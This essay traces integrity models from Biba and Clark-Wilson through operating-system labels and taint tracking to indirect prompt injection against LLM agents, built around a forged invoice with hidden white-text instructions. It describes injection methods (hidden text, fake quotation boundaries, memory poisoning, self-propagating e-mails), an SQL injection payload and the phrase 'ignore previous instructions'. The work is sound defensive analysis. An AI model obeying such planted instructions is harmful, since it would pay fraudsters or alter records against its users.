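The workshop's assurance group considered how to gain confidence in a system built on these rules. Earl Boebert of Honeywell wrote its report, and Clark, Lipner, Lee and Shockley were members. According to Katzke and Ruthberg, the group thought enforcing the E rules was a solved problem, since several existing or planned systems could enforce them. Most of its doubts concerned the C rules, above all the induction.

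The group objected that "valid" had no clear meaning. If it means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts with any change that keeps them balanced. A useful definition would need many more conditions, and each would have to hold for the whole system whenever every procedure preserved it locally. The group was not sure that enough such conditions existed. It challenged supporters to carry out the induction formally for even a trivial system.

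It also questioned how much protection the verification procedures add. Programmers would probably write them from the same specification as the transformation procedures, and most errors in specifications are omissions. If nobody thought of negative deposits when specifying the deposit procedure, the verification procedure would probably not check for them either.

Clark and Wilson conceded that "framework" might be a better word than "model". They agreed that verification procedures are necessary in practice because nobody fully trusts the other controls, just as companies balance their books every year despite careful daily work. They also acknowledged that their scheme relies more on people with special privileges than secrecy controls do, since people must register users, certify procedures and divide up duties. They thought the most important next step was to automate more of this work.

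The assurance group also objects that Clark and Wilson seem to assume a single authority that certifies everything, as in one large corporation. This matters for the stranger's invoice, because two companies that exchange invoices electronically have no such authority in common. The rules also do not cover signatures, which might at least show who sent a document. The company that receives an invoice therefore has to treat it as unconstrained data and check it again, however carefully the supplier's own certified procedures produced it.

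Robert Courtney, one of the workshop's speakers, doubted that any general integrity policy could work, because the quality that data need depends on their use. In his example, only the first three digits of a local telephone number must be correct to tell roughly where a person lives, but all seven must be correct to call that person. Under C5, a certifier could approve a procedure that checked only the first three digits, if that was all the original application needed. The number would then count as constrained data, and the author of a dialling program could not tell from that status that nobody had checked the other four digits.

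## Integrity levels in operating systems, 1986 to today

Biba gave little guidance on how to assign integrity levels to programs. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2000 that his model had received little practical use, partly because the levels were so hard to assign. Programmers who built integrity levels into operating systems had to choose a rule for assigning them.

### LOCUS and the credibility of software

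Computer viruses gave a practical reason to try integrity levels in operating systems. A virus copies itself into other programs and runs with the permissions of whoever starts them, so discretionary control does little to stop it spreading. Secrecy labels don't help either. Doug McIlroy and Jim Reeds of Bell Labs built a version of UNIX in which programs could read from lower secrecy levels and write to higher ones. The standard programs had to be at the lowest secrecy level so that everybody could run them, but the secrecy rules then let everybody write to them too, so only ordinary file permissions protected even the most trusted system programs.

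In 1986 Maria Pozzo and Terence Gray proposed a defence based on Biba's levels, which they implemented on LOCUS, an operating system that ran across several computers. Each program had a *credibility rating*, an estimate of its trustworthiness based on its origin. Ratings ranged from 0 for unsigned software to a maximum for software that somebody had signed and formally verified. According to the University of Illinois slides, each trusted file system contained software of a single credibility level.

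Each user also had a *risk level*, which started at the highest rating and which the user could lower. To run a program rated below that level, the user had to use the command "run-untrusted". If Dick had kept the highest risk level, he would have had to acknowledge that nobody had vouched for Harry's text editor before he could start it. But the command recorded only that Dick accepted the risk, and since he already trusted the editor, he would probably have typed it.

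A signature can reveal that a virus has altered a program after signing, but it can't show that the program was clean when it was signed. Anyone who steals the signing key can also sign an infected copy.

The scheme resembles strict integrity's rule for running program files, with an exception that users can invoke themselves. It does not cover the data that programs read. *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems* (Irvine and Levin, 2002) describes a more general policy, *program integrity*, which keeps Biba's limits on execution but drops those on reading files. Under this policy, the company's payment program would need a good rating to run, but it could read a stranger's invoice whatever the invoice's rating.

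### LOMAC on Linux

Timothy Fraser released LOMAC, a free extension for the Linux kernel, in 2000. He suspected that people would accept mandatory integrity controls on ordinary computers only if their existing software kept working and they had almost nothing to configure. He chose the low-water mark policy because it lets programs read anything.

LOMAC had two main levels. Fraser assigned them in advance, based on where Linux systems normally keep their files. The directories for system programs and settings were High, while users' home directories and data from the network were Low. Programs started High and dropped when they read something Low.

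This protected against intruders. A web server has to read requests from the network, so it is already Low when an intruder takes control of it with a malicious request. The intruder therefore can't replace system programs, even if the server runs with the administrator's permissions.

Under the low-water mark, programs that read Low data lost access to their own High files, as Biba had predicted. Fraser called this *self-revocation*. UNIX programs normally check their permission when they open a file and aren't written to handle losing it partway through, so they may fail or lose data. Fraser extended the model slightly to deal with the worst cases.

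Installing software is also awkward under this policy. An installer that reads a package from the network becomes Low and can no longer write to the system directories. Somebody has to exempt the installer or raise the package's label, which amounts to endorsement.

### Two modules in FreeBSD

FreeBSD, another free operating system descended from UNIX, includes both of Biba's stricter policies as optional modules. *mac_biba* enforces strict integrity, using labels that combine a grade from 0 to 65,535 with a set of up to 256 compartments. *mac_lomac* follows the low-water mark policy and uses only grades.

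The administrator assigns the labels. Users get theirs through their login settings, and the administrator can label files and network connections with separate commands. The modules allow very fine distinctions but provide no evidence to support them, so an administrator needs some other basis for giving a folder of invoices grade 10 rather than grade 20.

Both modules also have a special label, "equal", which counts as equal to every other label. A program with this label can read a Low invoice and write to the High list of payments. The label is convenient for software that cannot work under the rules, but it exempts the program from all of them.

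In mac_lomac, a program file can carry a second label, which a process takes on when it runs the file. A directory can also carry a second label, which sets the level of new files inside it. Neither label depends on the files' contents.

### Windows and the ring policy

Microsoft introduced integrity levels in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, and current versions of Windows still have them. The main levels are Low, Medium, High and System. An ordinary user's programs run at Medium, and programs that an administrator has approved for full powers run at High. Most files have no explicit label, and Windows treats them as Medium.

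By default, Windows stops a program from writing to an object above its own integrity level, even if the object's ordinary permissions allow it, but lets the program read objects at lower levels. This is effectively Biba's ring policy. Developers can also stop lower-level programs from reading or executing an object. These restrictions protect the object, but Windows has no corresponding setting that protects a program by enforcing Biba's ban on reading lower-level objects.

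Operating systems have mainly used the levels to confine programs that are likely to handle hostile data. In Vista, Internet Explorer could display web pages in a process at Low. If a malicious page took control of that process, it could not overwrite the user's documents, which were at Medium. The browser's developers chose the level based on the browser's job and did not have to judge individual pages.

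In the company's case, Windows would stop a browser process running at Low integrity from changing the list of payments, which is labelled Medium. But a payment program running at Medium could still copy the false account number into the list, as it could under Biba's ring policy.

Windows has a separate mark for downloaded files, usually called the *Mark of the Web*. A browser or mail program attaches it to record that a file came from the internet, and Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a restricted, read-only view. The mark can be lost. For example, some programs that unpack compressed archives have failed to copy it to the files inside.

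### Karger's trusted processes inside the rules

Strict integrity stops the payment program from reading an invoice, and an exemption such as FreeBSD's "equal" removes every restriction. Karger and colleagues looked for something in between while designing an operating system for smart cards. A bank or airline might let other companies install programs on these cards.

They give each process two integrity levels, one for reading and one for writing and executing. Write *r(s)* for the reading level of process *s*, and *w(s)* for the other:

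- *s* may observe *o* only if *r(s) ≤ il(o)*;
- *s* may modify *o* only if *il(o) ≤ w(s)*;
- *s* may run code from *o* within its own process only if *w(s) ≤ il(o)*.

If *r(s)* and *w(s)* are equal, these are the rules of strict integrity. If *r(s)* is below *w(s)*, the process may read data of lower integrity, check them and write the result at a higher level. This resembles Lee's partially trusted subjects. Karger and colleagues took the idea from the kernel sold by Gemini Computers, Shockley's employer.

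A particularly untrustworthy process could also have a reading level above its writing level, so that it receives only data unlikely to contain an attack. Everything it writes still gets a low label.

Biba's theorem still holds in a weaker form. If *w(s) ≤ r(s)* for every process on an information transfer path, then *il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ w(sᵢ) ≤ r(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ)* at each step, so integrity can't rise along the path. It can rise only in a process that breaks this condition, so an auditor can find all the places where endorsement might happen by listing the programs whose levels break it.

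The company could give a small input program *r* at Low and *w* at High, and keep the payment program at High for both. The input program reads the invoice, compares the account number with the record of known suppliers and passes only matching numbers to the payment program, which does not read the invoice itself.

The model also solves a problem with Biba's invocation rule, under which a Low mail program could not start a High program. Karger and colleagues add a CHAIN operation, which starts a separate process and hands over to it. CHAIN requires the new process's reading level to be no higher than the caller's writing level, and sets two conditions on secrecy. The Low mail program may therefore start the input program, which is fit to receive Low data, but not the payment program.

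Karger and colleagues rely on independent evaluation to decide which integrity levels a program should have. A laboratory examines the program under one of two published schemes, the European ITSEC or the international Common Criteria, and recommends a level. A certifying body then signs the program together with its permitted levels for reading and writing, and the operating system reads those levels when the program starts. The levels in their examples run from E1 to E6, which are ITSEC's assurance grades.

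Evaluation is expensive, so the design is meant to limit how much code needs it. In one example, a smart card records loyalty points for an airline and a car rental company. The rental company's program writes the points it has awarded to a file that carries both companies' secrecy categories. A guard program, the only one that needs the higher evaluation of E4, confirms that the file reveals nothing confidential about the rental business. It then removes the rental company's category so that the airline's program can read the points.

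This gives Biba's levels a source of evidence that his report lacked, for programs but not for data. An evaluator can confirm that the company's input program compares account numbers correctly, but cannot check invoices that have not yet arrived. Karger and colleagues also admitted that levels from very different evaluation schemes might not be comparable. They did not claim commercial success, since no earlier integrity model for business had achieved it.

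### Integrity capacity

An unreliable program can display even a correctly labelled file in a false form. Irvine and Levin examined systems that combine a carefully built security kernel with ordinary commercial software for users. Such a kernel can keep hidden code in a word processor from passing Secret data to a lower level.

Once the kernel has allowed a program to modify a file, it cannot check whether the program makes the change the user requested. Irvine and Levin conclude that a system can be trusted with modifiable data only up to the integrity of the components that handle the data on its way to and from the user. They call this limit the system's *integrity capacity*.

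Their argument starts from an assumption about modification. If component *c* changes object *o* into *o′*, then

integrity(*o′*) ≤ integrity(*c*).

A more conservative version also takes the quality of the original into account:

integrity(*o′*) = GLB(integrity(*c*), integrity(*o*)),

where GLB is the greatest lower bound. Under this version, a path through several components has the greatest lower bound of all their levels. The capacity of the whole system is the least upper bound over the paths that begin or end at a user interface, in other words the best that any of those paths can offer.

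Suppose the company keeps its list of payments in a High database on a High kernel, but the clerks can reach it only through a Low spreadsheet. Every path includes the spreadsheet, so the system's capacity is Low. This applies to reading as well. The spreadsheet might show a clerk the wrong account number while leaving the database untouched, and the clerk would then approve a payment based on false data.

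Irvine and Levin class commercial software as low-assurance at best. Its evaluators, if it has any, examine little or none of the code for hidden functions. Irvine and Levin cite the flight simulator that programmers hid in versions of Microsoft Excel as an example of such a function. Buyers also have little assurance that the copy they receive is the one the developers specified.

Irvine and Levin answer the objection that software companies have every reason not to corrupt their customers' data. They say that nobody would accept this argument for protecting military secrets, and that a system whose labels overstate the real integrity of its parts no longer matches its model. This is persuasive for evidence in court or software that controls medical equipment. But their assumption concerns how much reason people have to trust the result rather than whether it is correct, and an unevaluated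 word processor nearly always saves what the typist typed.

They also describe two ways to exceed the limit. One is to use only high-assurance components, as some aircraft systems do. The other is to keep low-assurance components from modifying the data. For instance, a trusted program at each end of a network can encrypt the traffic so that untrusted equipment in the middle can carry it but cannot alter it undetected.

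The argument still requires a level for each component. For secrecy, the Defense Department's guidance, known as the Yellow Book, included a table showing which evaluation a system needed, given the sensitivity of its data and the clearances of its users. Irvine and Levin point out that no such table existed for integrity, although Karger and others had suggested ways to derive labels from evaluations.

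### Labels inside a program

Operating systems usually label whole files and processes. *Taint tracking* labels individual values inside a running program. The programming language Perl has long had an optional mode that does this. It marks data from outside the program as tainted, and a value computed from tainted data generally becomes tainted too. Perl then blocks the use of tainted values in risky operations, such as running a system command or choosing a file to overwrite.

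Perl's taint mode applies a low-water mark to values instead of subjects. A payment program could still process standing orders after reading a stranger's invoice, because only the values derived from the invoice would be tainted. To remove the taint, a programmer normally matches the value against a pattern and extracts the part that fits. Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is sensible, so one that accepts any text removes the taint as easily as one that accepts only eight digits.

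Simple taint tracking can also miss cases where untrusted data determines which value the program sets. Suppose the program contains the instruction "if the invoice is marked urgent, set *pay_today* to yes". The sender controls whether *pay_today* is set to "yes", but the value would normally remain untainted because it comes from the program itself.

*Language-based information flow control* handles such cases by analysing the program's source code, often before the program runs. The programmer gives variables integrity labels, and the compiler rejects any assignment that would let Low data determine a High value. The compiler treats an assignment inside an "if" as depending on the condition, so it would reject the instruction about urgent invoices unless the programmer explicitly endorsed the sender's mark. The programmer still has to label the inputs correctly.

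### SQL injection and the fixed grammar

Keeping track of outside data matters most when a program puts them into a command. Many programs send commands to a database in SQL, a language for searching and changing records. Suppose the payment program looks up a supplier by joining the name on the invoice to the rest of a query:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = '` + name + `'`

For an ordinary name, this query finds one supplier. But a fraudster could enter `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name. The quotation mark after the *x* ends the name, and the database treats the rest as part of the condition. Since "a" always equals "a", the query returns every supplier's account. This is called *SQL injection*. An attacker may also be able to change or delete records by entering other text.

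The usual remedy is a *parameterised query*. The program sends the query with a placeholder, as in `WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the name separately. The database works out the command's structure from the query alone, so it treats whatever the fraudster wrote as a supplier name to search for.

This works because SQL has a fixed grammar, so the database's parser can determine which parts of the query are commands and where a value may go before it reads the value. Nobody has to decide whether a supplier's name looks malicious, and a legitimate name containing an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, causes no errors.

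The separation has limits. A placeholder can stand for a value, but generally not for the name of a table or column, so a program that takes those names from outside has to check them against a list of permitted ones. A different program might later join the stored name directly to the text of a query. A parameterised query will also store an account number even if it is false.

### What decides the label

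These systems differ in how they treat an invoice emailed by a stranger, but none labels it according to whether it is genuine.

| System | Status of the invoice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| LOCUS | No credibility rating | It is data, and only programs have ratings |
| LOMAC | Low | It came over the network |
| FreeBSD's mac_biba | Normally the level of the program that saves it | The administrator's settings for that program |
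| Windows | Medium, if an ordinary mail program saves it | The level at which the mail program runs |
| Karger and colleagues' model | Low, if the Low mail program saves it | The evaluation of the program that wrote it |
| Perl's taint mode | Tainted | It came from outside the program |

Programs got their labels from whoever wrote, installed or evaluated them, and data mostly got theirs from the channel they arrived through or the program that saved them. These rules are easy to apply because the system already has information about how a file arrived. But they are coarse, since an honest supplier's invoice and a fraudster's get the same label if they arrive by the same route. When a program examines the content, as Karger's guards and Perl's patterns do, someone has to specify in advance what content is acceptable, which is practical for an eight-digit account number.

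## Why text read by a language model is hard to label

Coarse labels matter less for an ordinary payment program, because it uses only the fields its programmer chose from the page. But any word a language model receives may change what it does next.

### A forwarded invoice under Biba's three policies

Suppose the company gives its accounts staff an agent that can read their mail and make payments. Maria tells it to pay an invoice that her colleague Paul forwarded. Paul's message contains a note from him, an e-mail from a supplier the company has used for years, and the invoice as an attachment. The e-mail says the supplier has changed banks, and the invoice gives the new account number. A line at the foot of the invoice, in white type that Maria would not notice, tells any software reading the page to add the new account to the company's approved list.

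Suppose we apply the policies in the MITRE report by labelling Maria's request, the agent and the payment tool High, and the forwarded message Low. Strict integrity then forbids the agent from observing the message (A3.6). The agent has only Maria's sentence, which contains neither an amount nor an account number, so it can't pay anyone.

Under the low-water mark policy, the agent may read the message but drops to Low (A3.1), after which it may not invoke the payment tool (A3.3). *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba's model to agents in this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends a similar rule, which he takes from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that a model processing text from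 some party should have only that party's privileges. The company doesn't let suppliers make payments from its bank account, so an agent reading a supplier's e-mail could not make one either.

The ring policy lets the agent read the message, keep its High integrity level and pay the invoice. Biba relied on program verification to confirm that a subject checks what it reads, but the subject here is a language model, and nobody knows how to prove that it will refuse every false invoice. The invoice can also influence the model that is supposed to check it.

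This assumes that the message is Low. If the mail system labels messages by the account that sent them, Paul's message is High, because Paul is an employee who has logged in. Strict integrity then lets the agent read it and pay. The money goes to whatever account is listed on the invoice, even though Biba's theorem about information transfer paths still holds.

### Four things a label might record

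Whether Paul's message should be labelled High or Low depends on which fact the label is meant to record, and there are at least four possibilities.

| What the label might record | In Maria's case | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Paul wrote the note, and somebody else wrote the e-mail and the invoice | A signature or an authenticated account, if it belongs to the writer |
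| Whether it arrived unaltered | Whether the account number is the one the sender put there | A signature over the exact text |
| Whether it is true | Whether the account is the supplier's and the company owes the money | Comparison with orders and records, or a telephone call |
| Whether its author may give orders here | Whether the supplier may choose the account, or change the approved list | A decision by Maria or the company |

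*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists what conventional security can contribute. A correctly verified signature ties a text to whoever holds the signing key, authentication identifies an account, and access controls protect records from unauthorised changes. This evidence comes from outside the text, so nothing written in the text can forge it. For example, a fraudster can put a bank's name in the sender's display name and the message, but cannot produce the bank's signature.

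Forwarding weakens this evidence. Paul's account shows that he sent the message, but it doesn't show who wrote the part he forwarded. He could have changed a digit in the quoted text by accident. To rule this out, the agent would need the supplier's signature on the original, and Paul's mail program would have to forward both unchanged.

Even perfect evidence about the author does not answer the third question. A thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send a false account number in an e-mail that comes from the right address and arrives unaltered. Designers often exclude this case. For example, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) assumes that the websites and contacts its user trusts have not been compromised. Somebody has to compare the data with the outside world, as Clark and Wilson accepted for bank balances.

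Text's authority to give instructions is separate from its origin and its accuracy. Ma and colleagues use the example of a signed advertisement, whose origin is certain but which should not direct the agent because the user never asked for it. Similarly, an honest supplier's invoice may give the correct account number, but that doesn't give the supplier authority to change the company's approved list.

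This authority also changes with the task. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a request to delete file 13. The words are the same whether they come from a user tidying up or from an attacker, and only the context distinguishes the two. Siu and colleagues therefore treat security as a relation between an action and its context. Biba's mandatory labels, by contrast, stay with an object for as long as it exists. If Maria asks tomorrow for a summary of Paul's message, nothing in it should lead to a payment, although the message and its label have not changed.

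To decide such cases at run time, a system would have to know where each input came from and which inputs contained the instructions behind a given action. Siu and colleagues define a function for each and call these functions *oracles*, meaning that they specify the information a perfect defence would need, whether or not anyone can build them. Ordinary record-keeping can often show where an input came from, but identifying which inputs contained the instructions requires working out what caused a neural network's output.

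### Indirect prompt injection and Lipner's two kinds of object

According to David C, the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the early cases, people attacked the system they were typing into, for instance to make it abandon its assigned task or reveal its hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user. Companies had begun to connect language models to search engines, mail and documents, so an attacker could put instructions where a model would later read them. The paper called this *indirect prompt injection*.

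They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on programs that complete code, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them, like the white type on the supplier's invoice. Greshake and colleagues also described instructions hidden in images, small injections that tell the model to fetch a larger one, and e-mails that could make an assistant send copies of the attack to other people.

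Processing untrusted text with a language model has been compared to executing arbitrary code. On Biba's machines, a program could read a file without running it, but a language model has only one way of taking in text, so it cannot separate the two.

Lipner's tables depend on that choice. In his terms, the standing instructions that the company writes for its agent are production code, labelled (IO, {IP}), and the invoice is production data, labelled (ISL, {IP}). These integrity labels keep clerks from reprogramming the system only if data cannot act as a program, which is why Lipner adds a rule that production users may execute only production code.

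The instructions and the invoice form a single sequence in the agent's context, so execution is not a separate step that this rule can control. If "execute" covers everything the agent reads, the rule forbids it to read invoices, but if the word covers only the company's own instructions, the rule does not apply to the white line on the invoice. Anyone who may write production data can then try to program the agent, including a supplier with no account on the system. Lipner also required a special process for installing a program, but every e-mail an agent receives may in effect install one without a controller's approval.

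David C makes the same point by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent by fixing the command before the value arrives. He writes that inside a language model there is only ever the "next token" (a word or part of one). He concludes that nobody may ever be able to eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them.

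His premise needs some qualification. Developers can mark data as data and train models to prioritise some sources over others, and a model trained this way does respond differently to data and instructions. But the difference is a learned tendency, whereas a database applies its grammar to every query. David C describes such methods as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

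Attackers have taken up the idea. Khodayari and colleagues (2026), cited by Seip and colleagues, crawled 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,300 injections, about one for every 78,000 addresses. Any single page is unlikely to contain one, but an agent that reads many pages a day for many users will come across some.

### Several authors in one message

Biba required enforcement to be as fine-grained as the policy. For Paul's message, the policy would have to distinguish between sentences, and even between parts of a line. In the subject line, Paul's mail program wrote "Fwd:" and the supplier wrote the rest. The program may also mark where the quoted e-mail begins and ends, but often only with ordinary characters that anyone can type. The supplier could put a fake closing mark in its e-mail, followed by a second "note from Paul" that appears to confirm the new account.

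The results tools return to an agent are mixed in the same way. Ma and colleagues point out that a result can combine fields the platform maintains, such as a sender's authenticated address, with text an attacker can write. A system that treats the whole result as trusted because the platform supplied it also treats the attacker's text as trusted.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have an even harder problem, because a picture of the screen doesn't show where one author's text ends. Seip and colleagues therefore base their labels on influence instead of authorship. They count a region as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. On a forum post, for example, the word "created" is trusted, but the time after it is untrusted because the poster chose when to post, even though the site's own software printed it.

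This definition suits the invoice. Suppose the company's accounts program imports the invoice and displays "Amount due: £1,840". The supplier determined the number, even though the program displayed it. If text is labelled by authorship, the whole line would probably be labelled as the company's, whereas if it is labelled by influence, the number is labelled as the supplier's and the words "Amount due" as the company's.

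Wrongly trusting a passage, which may let an attacker's words reach the part of the agent that can act, is worse than wrongly distrusting one, which only deprives the agent of some useful information, such as the text of a button. Seip and colleagues therefore start with everything hidden and reveal only what fixed rules identify as trusted. By their own measurements, with the model Qwen3.8-27B, this left none of the untrusted free text visible. An earlier method that starts with everything visible and hides what it identifies as untrusted left 44.1% of that text visible.

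Fine labels also break the assumption in Biba's lattice that a combination of High items is High. Seip and colleagues let their agent see an untrusted price or date, reasoning that such a short, regular value can't express an instruction. They withdraw this permission when neighbouring items in the same row or column would also become visible, because several harmless fragments could together form a sentence.

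### When the task requires following the text

The invoice includes an instruction near the account number for the payer to quote reference 4471. Maria wants the agent to follow that instruction, but not the one in white text at the foot of the page. Both come from the same author in the same document, so a label based on origin gives them the same status.

A system can't detect a hostile instruction by its effect on the agent either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that legitimate evidence also changes a model's behaviour, and that there is little point in fetching a document that doesn't influence the answer. The presence of an instruction is an equally poor sign of an attack. Siu and colleagues criticise definitions that count any prompt inside a data input as an attack, because a detector built on them would also flag instructions that the user wants carried out.

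*AgentWatcher* (2026) tries to write the exceptions into its rules for judging whether a text contains an injection. The rules exempt benign instructions that are necessary for the user's task, and content from the source that the task names. If the user asks the agent to read an e-mail from Alice, for example, instructions in that e-mail don't count as an attack. Maria named Paul's message. If the second exemption covers everything in the message, the white line is exempt. If it covers only what Paul wrote himself, the reference number is not exempt on this ground, and somebody must judge case by case whether such content is necessary for the task.

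*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the user's act as delegation. Someone who tells an agent to follow a recipe authorises its steps, within the scope of that request. But people rarely state the scope. "Pay the invoice" plainly covers the amount and the reference but not the approved list. Two careful clerks might disagree about whether it covers a change of bank.

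*PerMIT* (2026) removes this uncertainty with a strict rule that content from an untrusted source must not drive a sensitive action unless the user has explicitly authorised the exact value involved. Maria would then have to approve the new account number itself. Checking it against something other than the invoice would protect her, but she would also be doing the most important part of the job herself.

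Text can mislead an agent without giving any order. Qu and colleagues call this *judgement manipulation*, and their example is a paper that praises itself as the leading work in its field to win a better score from a reviewing agent. They define the protection they want as follows. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. Then

*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

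for every addition *δ* that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it wouldn't change the answer of a correct reasoner.

The condition is clear for the self-praising paper but less clear for the supplier's e-mail, which might say that the bill is overdue and that deliveries will stop tomorrow. This is a good reason to pay today if it is true, but fraudsters also make false claims like this to pressure people. Somebody has to know whether the sentence is true to decide whether it is relevant.

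### How low labels spread

A conventional payment program copies the account number from one field to another, and a taint tracker can follow it. A language model computes each word from the whole context, so any word in the context can affect any word of the output. The safe rule for a context of texts *x₁, …, xₙ* is therefore

*il(output) = min(il(x₁), …, il(xₙ))*.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this rule in its basic form, giving a model's response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. *SPA* (2026) likewise makes each step of an agent's plan no more trusted than the least trusted thing it depends on, including the condition that decided whether the step would run. If the agent pays today because the e-mail said the bill was overdue, the payment depends on the e-mail even when every number in the payment came from the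 company's own records.

The rule resembles the conservative version of Irvine and Levin's integrity capacity, with pieces of text in place of software components. It also brings back label creep. Suppose Maria next asks the agent, in the same conversation, to book a meeting room. Paul's message is still in the context, so the booking is Low, although the supplier has no reason to influence it. The agent's own answers are also Low, and they join the context.

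A more precise rule would have to trace individual values through the model, which *Kairos* (2026) calls an open problem. Labelling the whole context avoids this problem, but according to *Kairos* it taints much of what the agent produces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a partial remedy by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. With this method, the meeting room might no longer carry the invoice's label, but the payment still would, because it depends on the invoice.

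*GIF* (2026) labels each token and calculates how strongly each earlier token influenced a chosen word of the output. If these scores prove reliable, they answer much of the objection that labels must cover the whole context. But the account number in a payment will depend heavily on the invoice, whether the invoice is genuine or fraudulent. *GIF* acknowledges that its scores don't show whether an influence is harmful, and it tests using another language model to decide that.

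The rule of the lowest label also assumes that every text has a label. Agents often use tools whose results nobody has classified. *APPA* (2026) lets such results circulate with a partial label, which combines the lowest level known so far with a list of the sources still to be classified. This avoids blocking harmless intermediate steps too early.

### Summaries and stored memories

Suppose the agent is busy when Paul's message arrives, so it saves a note in a memory file that it can read in later conversations: "Supplier has moved to a new bank, account number as follows." A week later, Maria asks it to pay another of the supplier's bills, and the agent reads the note. The note counts as the agent's own if it is labelled by authorship, but as the supplier's if it is labelled by influence.

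To stop the indirect threats Biba describes, a system has to trace information back to its source. A mail program that copies a message doesn't change the words, so the copy can keep the original's label. A summary is newly worded and may combine ten messages from eight people. Giving it the lowest of their labels is safe, but that label then also covers the parts that came from more trusted senders. A system also can't simply forbid untrusted content in the output because, as *Kairos* observes, a summary of an e-mail legitimately contains the e-mail's text.

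Ordinary logs don't preserve the connection either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, explains that a log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an e-mail, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. An auditor who found the wrong payment would know that the agent had opened its memory file, but might not learn that the number in it came from an invoice.

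Greshake and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that an injection could survive across sessions by getting the model to copy it into memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also treats the recorded history of a memory as something an attacker can manipulate. It therefore ties a memory's authority to its origin, and raises that authority only when at least two independent parties support it. The paper counts parties as independent if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate organisations, and it presents the two-party requirement as a form of Clark and Wilson's separation of duty.

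Maria's case suggests that the definition of "independent" matters a lot. Paul and the supplier have separate accounts at separate organisations. But if Paul copies the new account number from the supplier's e-mail and gives it to the agent, two channels support the number even though it came only from the supplier.

### A check for every possible text

Clark and Wilson's rule C5 requires a valid transformation, or none, for every possible value of an untrusted input. An agent that refused every e-mail would comply, but a useful agent must accept some, so a certifier has to define which. This is easy enough for the account number, because a valid one might have eight digits and match the supplier's record. Nobody has a comparable definition for the text of an e-mail.

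The e-mail is hard to label because an agent reads it in order to interpret it, not because there are so many possible texts. There are about 10⁷¹⁵ possible messages of 500 characters using only lower-case letters and spaces, yet a parameterised query can safely accept any of them as a supplier's name, because the database doesn't have to interpret the name.

Many defences instead try to recognise hostile text. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Other defences use a language model to find injections. PromptArmor uses an off-the-shelf model, while PIA-Detection uses one that its developers trained further for the task. Qu and colleagues find no guarantee that either will catch every injection. TaskShield instead asks a language model whether each tool call serves the user's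 goal, but a determined attacker can try to deceive that model too. Such filters may stop most attacks and be well worth having, but an attacker whose first invoice fails can send another. The filters therefore can't satisfy C5, which allows no exceptions.

Seip and colleagues describe a kind of check, which they call *robust endorsement* following earlier work on programming languages, that can satisfy this requirement for some values. A component that hasn't seen the untrusted value first works out from trusted sources what the value should be. Ordinary software then compares the two, so the untrusted value can affect only whether they match. If the agent instead asked a second model whether the value looked right, text in the value could influence that model's answer. Their example is a software package whose name includes the claim that it is the right package.

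For Maria, this means comparing the account on the invoice with the supplier's account in the company's records. The check stops the fraud, but it also rejects an honest supplier that has changed banks, because no trusted source contains the new number yet.

Restricting the form of the answer doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose one model reads the e-mail and may tell the paying agent only whether the bill is overdue, with a "yes" or "no". The answer can't contain an instruction, and both values are valid in form, but Seip and colleagues argue that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent down the path an attacker wants. If "yes" means payment today without the usual delay, the supplier needs only to claim that the bill is overdue.

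### The model's own training text

So far, the agent has counted as High. But its model was trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Greshake and colleagues mention this in passing as one reason language models make up facts and repeat prejudices. This training also raises the question of what integrity level the model should have under Biba's rules.

Under the low-water mark policy, the training program dropped to Low when it read text from many unknown authors, so the model file it then wrote can be no higher. Strict integrity forbids a High subject to run a Low program file, so the company could not use the model for payments. Irvine and Levin's conservative formula gives the same result, because whatever a Low component modifies becomes Low.

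Anyone who treats an agent as trusted therefore endorses its model. Karger and colleagues could endorse a program based on a laboratory's examination of its code. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers that developers fitted to the training text, and an evaluator can't read these like code. The evidence for endorsing a model comes mainly from the developer's further training and from tests, which cover a sample of possible inputs.

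Seip and colleagues make such an endorsement openly when they count a model's own knowledge among the trusted sources that may confirm a value. In their example, the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post suggests "termcolor". The agent may use the package if the model has independently named it too. This gives reasonable protection against someone who writes a forum post today, since the post can't change a model that has already been trained. It gives less protection against someone who put the same false claim on many websites before the developer collected the training text.

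### The case for labelling by channel

Someone who builds these systems could object that attaching labels is easy and that only endorsement and granularity are hard. The software around the model can distinguish text Maria typed after logging in from text that came from the company's payment records or arrived by mail. It can label each text without reading it, and nothing written in the invoice can change the labels.

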